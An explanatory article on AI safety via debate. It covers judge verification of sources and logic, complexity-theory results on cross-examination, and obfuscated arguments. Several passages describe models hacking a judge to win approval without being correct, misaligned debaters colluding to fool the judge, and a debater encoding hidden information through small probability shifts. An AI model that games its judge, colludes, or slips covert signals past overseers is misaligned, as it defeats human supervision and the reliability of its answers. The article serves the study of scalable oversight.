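# Verifying the outcome of AI debates: can a judge check sources and logic?

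## What a debate asks its judge to do

AI safety via debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which is right. Developers can use the verdict as a reward in training, so that over many debates the systems learn to give answers that withstand criticism. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them.

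If a debate's judge rewards the argument that looks better, whether or not it is true, training will produce systems that are good at looking right. So it matters what the judge has to verify before ruling, and how much of that work the opposing debater can do instead.

### The 2018 proposal

For some tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for an AI system to imitate. For others, the person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as when a robot learns to do a backflip. For a third group, a person can do neither, because the answer is too complicated or its flaw too subtle. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might also be flawed, and so might the reply. In a debate, the systems continue exchanging objections until the judge has enough information to decide.

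In a debate, two debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then the judge picks a winner. The judge might be told, for example, to choose "the agent who said the most useful true thing". One debater's gain is the other's loss. The same model can play both sides, as Go programs do when they train against themselves. This keeps the debaters evenly matched; a much stronger debater might tell lies that the weaker one could not refute. After training, developers can use the opening answer without running the debate.

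Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice, the first debater, answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange stops when one side has nothing left to say that it expects to change the judge's mind, not when the judge feels sure, because the judge may have felt sure about Bali before anyone mentioned passports. Alice cannot switch to Hawaii halfway through, because changing her answer concedes the debate.

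All the points and counterpoints that bear on such a question form a tree with far too many branches for a person to read. A debate follows a single path through it. If both debaters are strong and always choose their best move, the end of that path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, an amateur can estimate which of two Go professionals is better by watching them play one game, without being able to evaluate the moves. An analogy with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, supports this. Because the debate follows a single path, a debater needs to expose only one flaw in the opponent's case, whereas competitive human debaters lose credit for every argument they leave unanswered.

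The proposal rests on one premise, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may depend on the setting. If the premise holds, they hope that training will reach a point where neither debater can gain by changing strategy, and that both will then tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

The first test in "AI Safety via Debate" used images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and the judge, a small image classifier, saw only the pixels they took turns revealing. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six randomly chosen pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels and had to commit to their digits in advance, the honest debater beat every available lie on 88.9% of the images. Without that commitment, the figure dropped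 to 74.4%, since the liar could adapt its claim as the debate went on.

However, neither debater could fake a pixel. Irving and colleagues say debate requires evidence like this, because nobody can usefully debate whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever uncovers the coin. A debater who cites a report has not yet shown the judge any such evidence.

### Winning and being right

A debater's reward depends on what the judge believes at the end, so the truth affects the reward only as far as the judge can recognise it. If the judge makes the same mistake repeatedly, training will reward whichever debater exploits it. Researchers call this judge hacking. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a failure in which AI systems learn to exploit a judge's prior beliefs, intuitions and biases.

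The effect is easy to produce when there is no opponent. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small language models on school mathematics and rewarded them whenever a judge model accepted their solutions. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance rate on test problems rose from 69% to 90% over 150 training steps, while the share of correct answers fell from 61% to 59%. When the reward was based on the correct answers instead, the same training improved that model's accuracy by about five percentage points, so the judge was probably why accuracy had not improved. In another pairing, a larger judge accepted a smoothly written solution that worked out, step by step, that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41.

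In a debate, an opponent is supposed to point out flaws in the other side's argument. To find out whether having an opponent helps the judge, researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which nobody objects. A single adviser, the consultant, argues for an answer that the experimenters have assigned, right or wrong, and the judge may ask questions before deciding. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) established this baseline. Carro and colleagues use it to stand for ordinary training on human feedback, where an evaluator sees one answer and no criticism of it. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be right half the time, and can do better only by rejecting some of the wrong answers. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel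 and colleagues, 2024) adds a baseline in which the judge answers without any AI help. Without it, debate could look effective when the judge already knew the answer.

### Five things a judge could check

Suppose a town wants to know whether its library would lend more books if it opened on Sundays. Alice says yes. She cites a county library service report which found that branches that opened on Sundays lent 12% more books, and she concludes that this branch would too. Bob says no.

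A judge who wanted to rule for Alice on the merits would have to settle five things. The report has to exist and to come from the county library service, since language models sometimes invent references. It has to contain the finding Alice attributes to it; the 12% might refer to visitors rather than loans. It has to be reliable, which is doubtful if branch staff did the counting themselves over four weeks in December. Alice must not have left out contrary evidence, such as a later report in which weekday loans fell by as much as Sunday loans rose. Finally, the conclusion has to follow from the evidence. If the county opened only its busiest branches on Sundays, those branches might have lent more books anyway.

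These checks call for different abilities. Anyone with access to the report can confirm that it exists and check what is in it. Deciding whether four weeks in December are enough takes some knowledge of how libraries work. Spotting the faulty inference takes attention but no documents. The omission is hard to detect, because a judge could study Alice's whole argument and the whole report without learning that a later report exists. One fault can be enough to defeat the argument, so a judge who has confirmed the quotation still knows little about whether the argument is sound.

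### Checking everything, or only what the opponent disputes

Some judges check the whole argument directly. Formal proof, in which a program inspects every step, is the extreme case. Direct checking does not depend on the opponent's honesty or skill, but it takes more work as the argument gets longer, and the judge must be competent to do it. Debate is meant for questions beyond the judge's ability, where the judge lacks that competence.

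The other kind of judge delegates the checking to Bob, who has every reason to look for a fault in Alice's case. The judge accepts what Bob leaves alone and examines only what Bob disputes. Irving and colleagues describe a game like this in which two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each may reveal one genuine pixel to the judge. If Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it is not, Bob can reveal it and win. If Bob does nothing, the judge can treat the claim as conceded, and most of the time nobody has to reveal a pixel.

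In the library debate, delegation changes the judge's task as follows:

| Fault in Alice's case | What Bob can do | What the judge still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The report does not exist | Demand a copy | See whether Alice can produce a genuine one |
| The 12% refers to visitors | Quote the relevant line | Compare the quotation with the report |
| Staff counted for only four weeks | Point to the page on methods | Decide whether this matters |
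| A later report found no overall gain | Cite the later report | Check that report's existence, content and reliability |
| The county chose its busiest branches | Name the faulty step | Follow the reasoning |

Delegating checks to Bob saves the judge the most work when Bob can point to a line on a page. It saves less when the question is whether a source is reliable, because Bob can raise the issue but the judge must still decide how much it matters. Delegation is almost essential for finding omitted evidence, since the judge would otherwise have to search for reports that nobody has mentioned. But Bob's own citation then needs checking too, because Bob may have invented the report.

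Irving and colleagues illustrate how much a judge might delegate with an imagined proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729, Bob says that the lemma follows from an earlier theorem, and they narrow the dispute to one small inference. The judge may be able to check its form without understanding its terms. Irving and colleagues expect this to leave readers uneasy, and ask whether a debater could slip in a statement that appears logical but contains a hidden flaw.

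The arrangement depends on Bob wanting to win and being able to find the fault. Brown-Cohen and Kenton point out in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that two systems that are already misaligned could collude to fool the judge. Some false arguments may also have a flaw that neither debater can locate. Even capable debaters make mistakes. Michael and colleagues, whose debaters were people arguing about a story, note that a debater who has misread it may make a false claim without lying, or stay silent without admitting anything. If Bob does expose a flaw, this helps only if the judge recognises it as one, as Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*.

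Some researchers want to combine the two kinds of judge. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on his group's research, describes a judge who rules with confidence only after seeing a fully satisfactory case for one answer. Debaters have to support factual claims with evidence, such as links to scientific papers or code that the judge can run. If Alice argues better than Bob but leaves questions open, the judge should put the odds at 50-50. Bowman calls the demand for a complete case somewhat redundant with the opponent's criticism, but he wants both because the demand alone would work only if human reasoning were close to infallible. Many debates end without an answer under this standard, which he accepts as long as the answers they do produce are right.

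### The visitor to 1800

In 2022, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn and Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the study by Kenton and colleagues, disagreed mainly about how well a judge can evaluate a debate without understanding its subject. Hobbhahn had published a list of assumptions that he thought debate relied on and that might not hold. He said he wrote it in about five hours, and he revised it twice as Shah raised objections.

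Hobbhahn's central example is a time traveller who must convince a judge from 1800 that he played Fortnite, an online video game, before his trip, while an equally knowledgeable opponent denies it. Hobbhahn argued that the traveller would first have to establish electricity, screens, computers and the internet, none of which the judge could verify, and that the opponent would need to defeat only one of these subclaims. Shah replied that the judge does not have to understand electricity, only to find the claim about it more plausible than the counterclaim. He added that the opponent has to pick one subclaim to attack and stay with it, so the debate follows a single path however large the full explanation is. Hobbhahn accepted this but still expected practical problems with questions that need very long explanations.

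Hobbhahn also worried that a debater who wants to win will choose a one-sentence falsehood when explaining the truth would take a course in economics. Shah answered that the opponent does not have to teach the course. The opponent can say that matters are not so simple, give one reason, and keep pointing out flaws. This answer swayed Hobbhahn more than anything else in the exchange, though he stayed somewhat less confident than Shah that debate would always reach the best-reasoned view.

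Hobbhahn's most persistent objection was about deception. Suppose that accepted physics is badly wrong and both debaters know it. The honest debater has to defend a strange new theory, while the dishonest one can argue from the textbooks, and a judge who stops early will reward the dishonest one. The reply is again that the honest debater can start with inconsistencies in the old theory and introduce the new one gradually. By the end, both men agreed that the outcome depends on whether lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Hobbhahn thought refutation was easier than he had at first.

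Shah's replies are most convincing where an objection comes down to something the judge can look at. Bob, for example, can show that the 12% refers to visitors without explaining why people borrow books. The man from 1800 has a harder task, because he has to draw on what he already believes to decide which of two claims is more plausible, and those beliefs count heavily against a glass window in which strangers on different continents fight one another. The traveller needs a chain of reasoning that ends in something the man can see or test. Shah's argument works only if such a chain exists and the judge is patient enough to follow it.

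### What the later rounds are for

Abram Demski objected, in connection with his 2020 essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, that if Bob never gets to reply, Alice's best strategy is to offer the most convincing argument available, which may have little to do with the truth. The complexity analogy treats the judge as a limited but reliable checker, so even an opening statement is useful because the judge can verify the answer Alice supplies. Demski's judge has weak spots, like someone choosing a delivery route who approves any proposal containing the word "peaceful" without checking the distances. For such a judge, later rounds correct errors caused by the first rather than extend the range of questions that a debate can settle.

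Demski was also uneasy about delegation. To settle the largest problems, the judge must accept claims about huge computations until someone refutes them, which amounts to assuming that at least one debater is honest. He preferred a judge who weighs each claim on its merits, and accepted that debate might then reach only answers the judge could have verified directly.

Shah suggested letting the judge say "I don't know" and rewarding neither debater in that case, which would make a single step useful again. This is close to Bowman's 50-50 verdict. It helps a judge who realizes they don't know enough to decide, but not the man who approves of peaceful routes, who doesn't realize this.

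Demski hoped that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation of what is wrong with it that the judge would accept. But good arguments may also have convincing false defeaters, and then the verdict can depend on who speaks last. He tried to calculate how large an advantage truth would need. In his version of the game, a debater gains one point for an apparently decisive objection but loses two if the other side then defeats it, so objecting gains points on average only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to be defeated. Under this scoring, lying would have to be more than twice as hard as telling the truth. The ratio depends on the scoring, which he later conceded he had little argument for preferring. Still, in his calculation the 2018 premise becomes a matter of degree. He adds that some lies are easier than others, so a debater can look for the easy ones.

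When Alice misreports a figure, leaves out a report or draws a conclusion that does not follow, Bob's objection should lead the judge to a check that the judge can carry out correctly and with less effort than checking everything. The evidence therefore has to show how often this happens.

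## Theory: how little a judge must check when an opponent points to the error

If the opponent can always point to the error, a judge needs to check very little. The evidence comes from complexity theory, where researchers model the people and AI systems in a debate as idealised computations and prove what each can do.

### A weak verifier, two strong provers and an oracle

Complexity theorists call the judge a verifier and the debaters provers. The verifier is a program that has little time and can't rely on either prover to be honest. The provers can compute much more, and in the simplest versions they can compute without limit. Each question has a yes-or-no answer and is written as a string of n bits (zeros and ones). Theorists call work polynomial if it grows like n, n² or another fixed power of n as questions get longer, and they treat that as manageable. Work that doubles with every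 added bit is exponential and soon exceeds what any computer could do.

Because nobody can write human judgment down as a program, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) represents it as an oracle, a black box that answers a question yes or no in one step. The verifier's queries to the oracle represent questions put to a person, so their number measures the human work. Debaters can also query the oracle, but this represents predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time. The oracle can also represent search results or sensor readings.

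### From checking one answer to judging a debate

A judge who works alone can settle questions in P, the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. If one AI system supplies an answer with supporting evidence, the judge only has to check it, and can therefore settle questions in NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found. For example, filling in a huge sudoku grid may take very long, but checking a completed grid is quick. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate extends the judge's range to PSPACE, the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is almost certainly much larger.

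In the table, H is the judge's procedure, q is the question, and x and y are statements by Alice and Bob.

| Arrangement | When the answer is yes | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The judge answers alone | H approves q | P |
| The judge checks one answer | There is an x such that H approves q with x | NP |
| Alice speaks, Bob replies | There is an x such that, for every y, H approves q with x and y | Σ₂P |
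| The number of turns grows polynomially with the question | "There is" and "for every" keep alternating | PSPACE |

The proof relies on the fact that every PSPACE problem has an equivalent form in which "there is" and "for every" alternate in this way. That form describes a game in which Alice chooses a statement at each "there is" and Bob chooses one at each "for every". If both play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when the answer is yes.

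Irving and colleagues give the example of counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. Bob asks for the count in each half. She says 15 below 50, which is right, and 11 from 50 to 99, which is one too many. Bob picks the upper half, and Alice has to split that count in the same way. Her two counts must add up to the false total, so at least one of them is false at every split. After six choices, Bob might have narrowed the dispute to her claim that 91 is prime. The judge only has to check that each pair of counts adds up and that 91 is 7 times 13. For the numbers below 2²⁰⁰, about 10⁶⁰ of them, the same procedure takes only 200 halvings.

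A second debater would be unnecessary if every question had a precise mathematical definition. Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that a weak verifier can check any PSPACE problem by questioning a single untrusted prover. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that his theorem fails once the calculation includes queries to a black box, such as human judgment. With two competing provers, the verifier can still check such calculations.

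Irving and colleagues call the comparison with complexity classes an analogy and do not expect any trainable system to solve all of PSPACE. They use the analogy to argue that, with perfect play, the debaters' abilities limit what a debate can settle, and the judge's weakness matters little.

### Counting the bits a judge reads

A polynomial-time judge may still have to read a great deal. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function f, written DQC(f), as the smallest number of bits the judge can read while the honest debater is still able to force the right verdict against any opponent. The count includes bits read from both the question and the transcript, and the judge may choose each bit based on the ones already read. Unread bits don't count, so the transcript can be any length.

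To bound this number, they describe the calculation that answers the question as a circuit, a network of logic gates. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one. An AND gate outputs 1 if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is. Everyone knows the layout of the circuit. Alice claims that the final output is 0, and Bob claims that it is 1. They then follow the rule called cross-examination, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in 2020:

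1. Alice writes down the output of every gate.
2. Bob names one gate. It can be a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or the final gate if Alice has written 1 there.
3. The verifier reads Bob's choice, then Alice's value for that gate and the values of its two inputs.
4. If the gate breaks its rule, or if it is the final gate and its value is 1, Bob wins. Otherwise Alice wins.

Numbering the gates takes log(size) bits, where size is the number of gates and the logarithm is to base 2. The verifier reads that number and three values, so

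DQC(f) ≤ log(size) + 3.

A three-gate circuit shows why the honest side wins. The input bits are 1, 0, 0 and 1. Gate 1 is an OR gate on the first two bits, gate 2 is an OR gate on the last two, and gate 3 is an AND gate on the outputs of gates 1 and 2. All three should output 1, but Alice claims that the answer is 0. If she writes the gate outputs as 1, 0, 0, Bob points to gate 2. The verifier reads her 0 and the gate's inputs, 0 and 1, and sees that an OR gate should output 1. If she writes 1, 1, 0, the error is at gate 3, because an AND gate with two 1s as inputs should output 1. If she writes 1, 1, 1, she has conceded that the answer is 1.

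The same reasoning works for any circuit. The first gate where Alice writes a false value still has correct inputs, so her output cannot follow from them, and Bob can point to that gate. When Alice is right and writes the true values, every gate follows its rule and Bob has no error to point to. She cannot misstate the question either, because gates at the edge of the circuit take their inputs from the question, which the verifier reads directly.

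In a circuit with about a million (2²⁰) gates, the gate's number takes 20 bits and the values take three. The verifier therefore reads 23 bits, less than a computer normally uses to store three letters. For a circuit with a billion gates, it would read 33 bits.

This short check depends on a very long statement from Alice, who writes out a million values so that the verifier can look at two or three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a game with a short transcript, in which the debaters start at the final gate and take turns choosing which wire to follow back towards the input. The verifier reads every choice and then one bit of the question, so the number of bits it reads is the circuit's depth (the number of gates on its longest path) plus one. For a million-gate circuit that is 1,000 gates deep, the verifier reads 1,001 bits, compared with 23 in cross-examination.

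### Everything in PSPACE, for a multiple of log n

Cross-examination can also take over the verifier's own work. Suppose that a debate already settles some PSPACE problem, but that the verifier needs a long calculation to turn the transcript into a verdict. Alice can write out that calculation too, gate by gate, and Bob can name the gate where it goes wrong. The verifier then checks one gate instead of doing the calculation. Because a polynomial-time verifier's circuit has polynomial size, the logarithm of that size is at most a fixed multiple of log n. This gives one half of the main theorem in the 2026 paper:

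PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

O(log n) means "at most a fixed multiple of log n". The suffix "/poly" means the program may use a helper text of polynomial length, which can depend on the question's length but not its content.

Conversely, no problem outside PSPACE/poly can be judged by reading only O(log n) bits. A verifier that reads ℓ bits can follow at most 2^ℓ routes through the material, because each bit sends it one of two ways. If ℓ = a log n for some constant a, there are at most nᵃ routes. A helper text of polynomial length can list them all, and the debaters can leave out any round that no route reaches.

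Counting routes also gives a lower bound. If the answer depends on every bit of the question, as when the question is whether a string contains an odd number of ones, then every bit must lie on some route. Otherwise, changing a bit could change the right answer without changing the verdict. With fewer than log n queries, the routes cannot reach all n bits. Random sampling lowers this bound only slightly, since a verifier that may be wrong a third of the time must still read at least log n − 3 bits. *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions* (1995) had already shown that a verifier that flips coins can settle PSPACE problems by reading a constant number of bits of the debate, but that count excludes the bits it reads of the question.

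The number of queries that Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove sufficient depends on the size of the verifier's circuit. For an input of n = 1 million bits and a circuit of n³ gates, it is 63. Their illustration, that a million bits takes only around 20 queries however complex the problem, is too generous, because 20 is the lower bound. Even so, 63 is tiny. It may be hard to find out whether any practical problem needs much more than log n queries, because proving that some problem in NP needs log n + 6 would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates, and the best comparable lower bound so far is about 5n.

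### Debaters with limited computing power

These results don't limit how much work the debaters must do. The fastest known method for counting the primes below 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, so an honest Alice would need about 10³⁰ steps for n = 200. No trained model could do that, and a dishonest debater might do well simply because finding the honest answer takes too much computation.

The 2023 paper studies doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time and the verifier needs far less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that if a calculation takes T steps, including steps that call for human judgment, an honest debater can win with work proportional to T log T, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The protocol is again cross-examination, a term that in this paper also covers questioning separate copies of a debater that cannot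 see one another's answers. Alice writes out all T steps, Bob names one, and the verifier checks it, putting at most one question to a person. The motivating case is a long legal contract, where one misplaced comma can cost millions. A rater would see only a few sentences, however long the contract.

The guarantee covers fewer problems than PSPACE contains. Alice must be able to produce a complete record that people could check from beginning to end, given enough time. The theorem does not apply if an AI system's reasoning can't be written out as such a record at a manageable length.

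People also disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved a version for an oracle that answers yes with some probability. In their example, a researcher asks an AI system whether published studies show that caffeine helps college students learn, and tells it to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of raters would see a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes the estimate, the verifier asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who see a clear flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

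The number of human queries grows as K², where K measures how strongly the final result reacts to shifts in human judgment. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of a final yes shifts by at most K times that amount. K can be as large as T, the number of steps in the calculation, and the method only saves work if K is well below the square root of T. If K does not grow with T, neither does the number of queries, but it can still be very large. With the constants in the published protocol, a calculation with K = 1 requires about 20 million samples of human judgment on the disputed step, though a tighter analysis might reduce this enormously.

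### What has to be true of the judge, the opponent and the rules

In the million-gate example, the verifier never misreads a gate. In the 2023 model, human answers define what is correct (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026, *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*). The noisy version therefore tolerates raters who differ at random but not raters who share a mistake, because a mistake most of them make counts as correct. The theorem guarantees the verdict people would have reached by judging every step, so the verdict is only as reliable as their judgment of single steps.

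Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute suggest a partial remedy in *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*. Bob may overturn the judge's answers to a small fraction of questions of his choice, so Alice can win only with an argument that survives that many errors. It is hard to decide which set of questions the fraction should be measured over. People might be wrong about 1% of the questions they normally meet but most of the strange ones that trained debaters learn to ask. The proposal also needs an estimate of how often people err, and many of the questions that matter have no known answers to compare theirs with.

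A judge's errors may matter even more while debaters are being trained. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that most earlier theory analyses a game between debaters who already know how the judge decides. A winning strategy can exist without training finding it. In their model, debaters must learn the judge's standards one verdict at a time. The paper constructs problems that opposing debaters cannot learn at all, although cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. It also shows that for any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, a learner's error rate can eventually fall to the error rate of its feedback.

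Bob must also be able to find the error. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the major obstacle for earlier debate protocols is arguments whose flaw neither debater can feasibly find. *How to Avoid Debate* criticizes debate for relying on two models of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. It proposes a method with a single prover, which works even with human judgment as an oracle, provided that either the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the human answers were wrong or the oracle has a special algebraic structure.

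Finally, everyone has to agree on what a step is and when it is valid. A circuit settles this in advance, since each gate comes with its rule. In the library debate, Bob would point to Alice's step that this branch resembles the ones in the report, but no table of allowed inputs and outputs shows whether it is similar enough. Alice could break the step down into opening hours, neighbourhood and stock, which would each be easier to check, but somebody would still have to decide which similarities matter and how many are enough. The 2023 model lets a person make such decisions through the oracle, but only as part of a procedure that both debaters have accepted. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens to their bound when the judge is a language model or another system whose workings the debaters cannot inspect, and how queries about human values would add to the total.

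### A bit read is not a minute of work

Debate query complexity and the oracle model's query count can't be converted into hours of human time unless we know what the disputed step looks like. Debate query complexity measures how much the judge must read. In a circuit, reading is nearly all the work, because anyone can see what an OR gate should output. But a judge could read the sentence "this branch resembles the others" in seconds and then need a week of comparing branches to find out whether it is true. The oracle model counts queries instead, and answering a single query, such as whether a clinical trial has a clear flaw, could take an expert an afternoon.

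Zhang and colleagues try to account for the human reviewer's limits. Their model has one AI system and no opponent. The reviewer's chance of carrying out a check correctly depends on effort, expertise and how demanding the check is, and tiredness limits the number of checks. Someone who can easily compare two entries in a conference schedule may be unable to verify a long proof in one go. Splitting up the work makes each check easier, but it spreads a fixed amount of effort more thinly and gives a true claim more chances to fail by accident. In one example, five small random checks of a matrix multiplication meet the accuracy targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same total effort does not. This supports the idea behind cross-examination, that a small local check can be more reliable than a large one. But the researchers assumed the figures for mental load and tested no people,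 and the benefit disappears if the local check is nearly as demanding as the original task.

### Winning honestly and still steering the judge

Even if every condition holds, the guarantee covers only the question under debate. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) considers a debater who wants to win and also to convey something else. Suppose Alice argues, correctly, that a bridge is unsafe. She could prove it in many ways, so she picks the evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge correctly rules that the bridge is unsafe but also forms an opinion about who is to blame. Bob has no false statement to attack and gains nothing by correcting an impression that does not affect the verdict, so the judge cannot rely on him for this check.

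A correct answer can carry extra information even when none is intended. Holland and colleagues describe a program that must find any marked item in a long list, where one half of the list contains three times as many marked items as the other. The program picks items at random until it hits a marked one. Its answer is always correct, and three times out of four the item is in the half with more marked items, so its position also suggests which half that is. If the program can decide where to look first, it can choose what its answer signals, and every answer will still be correct.

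They then prove that the 2023 protocol for noisy judgment allows this. Alice has to report a probability at every step, and the protocol tolerates small inaccuracies because both debaters can only estimate. She can shift all her reports slightly upwards if some hidden claim is true and slightly downwards if it is false. Shifts below a certain size change her chance of winning by little more than one percentage point, but the information they reveal grows at least in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the shift. With K = 1, that size is less than 1/2,400, so by this bound a debate might need several million steps before the shifts clearly revealed whether the hidden claim was true.

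The proof is narrower than the bridge example. It measures how much information the transcript contains, not whether a judge's beliefs change. It also assumes the whole transcript is visible, so it applies more to people who read entire debates, or study stored transcripts later, than to a verifier who looks at a single step. The bridge example requires only a judge who reads Alice's evidence and draws further conclusions from it.

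As a partial fix, Holland and colleagues let Bob object when the probabilities Alice reports have drifted in one direction over many steps, even if no single report is far enough off to lose her the debate. Checking 100 steps together can expose a drift about a tenth as large as checking one step can. But the verifier then has to examine all 100 steps, which loses some of the reduction in checking that made cross-examination attractive. The check also catches only drifting probabilities. Alice could still choose to show the judge photographs of rusted bolts instead of an engineer's load calculations, when both are genuine and either would prove the bridge unsafe.

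## Theory: false arguments in which neither debater can find the flaw

The circuit results assume that Bob can find the gate where Alice's calculation goes wrong. In 2019, a team at OpenAI began testing debate with people in every role. The hardest problem they faced was a kind of false argument whose flaw the honest debater could not find.

### Physics debates at OpenAI

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the first debates, from the second half of 2019. The debaters were researchers and contractors who stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They understood physics well, and the judges knew much less. The team settled on problems from the book *Thinking Physics*, which need little calculation but confuse most people. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays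 the same when the ice melts. One debater defended the right answer honestly, and the other defended a clearly worse answer by any means that worked. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

At first, the debaters exchanged free-text messages of up to 350 characters, and workers hired through the website Mechanical Turk judged the transcripts. The team worried that these workers were rushing, but the results were still unreliable with smart, motivated judges who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate.

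Dishonest debaters had several ways to avoid losing. When an honest debater asked what would happen if the density of the ice varied, the opponent pretended not to understand and asked a question in return, to regain control of the exchange. Other dishonest debaters broke the problem into the wrong parts. Their claims about the parts were all true but together suggested the wrong answer, so checking each claim would not have helped the judge.

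The team responded with stricter rules. Each debater had to support an answer with a few short claims and object to specific claims by the opponent. Each new round focused on one disputed claim, and the judge decided the debate on the last and narrowest dispute. By December 2020, when Barnes and Christiano published *Debate update*, honest debaters could also dispute whether a set of true claims supported the conclusion, which addressed misleading framing. Debaters now lost a small part of their score when they chose the next claim to dispute, so a dishonest debater could no longer stall by repeatedly raising the same point.

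Short claims, however, are easy to reinterpret. In a debate about an iceberg with an air bubble, the dishonest side argued that once the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, so water spills out of the tub. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but the total displacement need not, so the argument doesn't show that water spills. If "the iceberg" includes the air, an increase in its displacement would cause a spill, but its displacement doesn't change. The dishonest debater could switch to whichever meaning protected the step being challenged, and the honest debater had little room to explain the switch in 250 characters.

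To prevent this, the team let a debater question a copy of the opponent, saved when the opponent made the ambiguous statement. The copy has no information about which step is now in dispute. If it always gives the same meaning, the honest debater attacks the step that this meaning makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues called this rule cross-examination too, but it differs from the rule in which one debater writes out all the steps and the other points to one. Developers can easily save a copy of an AI system, but human debaters had to use substitutes, such as a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the ambiguous statement.

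### A flaw that neither side can locate

These rules help an honest debater who knows what is wrong with the opponent's argument. In one debate, Beth Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. She was confident that it squirts equally far from both, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But when playing the dishonest side, she could argue that one pipe would squirt farther because of Bernoulli's principle, which says that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. When playing the honest side, she could not say what was wrong with this argument, even though she knew everything her opponent knew.

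An obfuscated argument, as Barnes and Christiano call it, has a few false steps among too many to search. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which steps are wrong.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) uses prime numbers to illustrate the problem. If Alice claims that 91 is prime, Bob can name its factors. But suppose the number has 617 digits and is the product of two secret primes. Both debaters can quickly establish with a standard test that it is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. The security of RSA encryption depends on this difficulty.

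Alice claims that the number is prime anyway. She divides the smaller numbers, from 2 upwards, into 1,000 ranges, choosing the boundaries so that each range seems equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that none of them does. At most two of these 1,000 claims are false. Bob has to dispute one of them and can only guess, so his chance of choosing a false one is at most 1 in 500. Even if he succeeds, the range is still enormous, so Alice splits it into 1,000 smaller ranges and he has to guess again. Three rounds of splitting produce a billion possible ranges, of which at most two contain a factor. Almost every time, the judge examines a range with no factor in it, and Alice wins. Bob could protect himself by checking every range, but debate is supposed to make that work unnecessary.

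The same thing can happen without large numbers. Barnes and Christiano give a method for defending a false conclusion F. Alice takes a claim A that has about an even chance of being true and argues in two steps: A is true, and if A is true, then F is true. Exactly one step must be false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. She can defend each step in the same way with a new uncertain claim, which gives four statements, again with exactly one false. After ten rounds, she has 1,024 statements, and only one is false.

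Suppose both debaters in the library debate know from other towns that opening on Sundays does not increase total loans. Alice could still claim that most Sunday visitors would be people who cannot come on other days, and that if so, total loans would rise. One of these claims must be false, but without data about the visitors, Bob cannot tell which.

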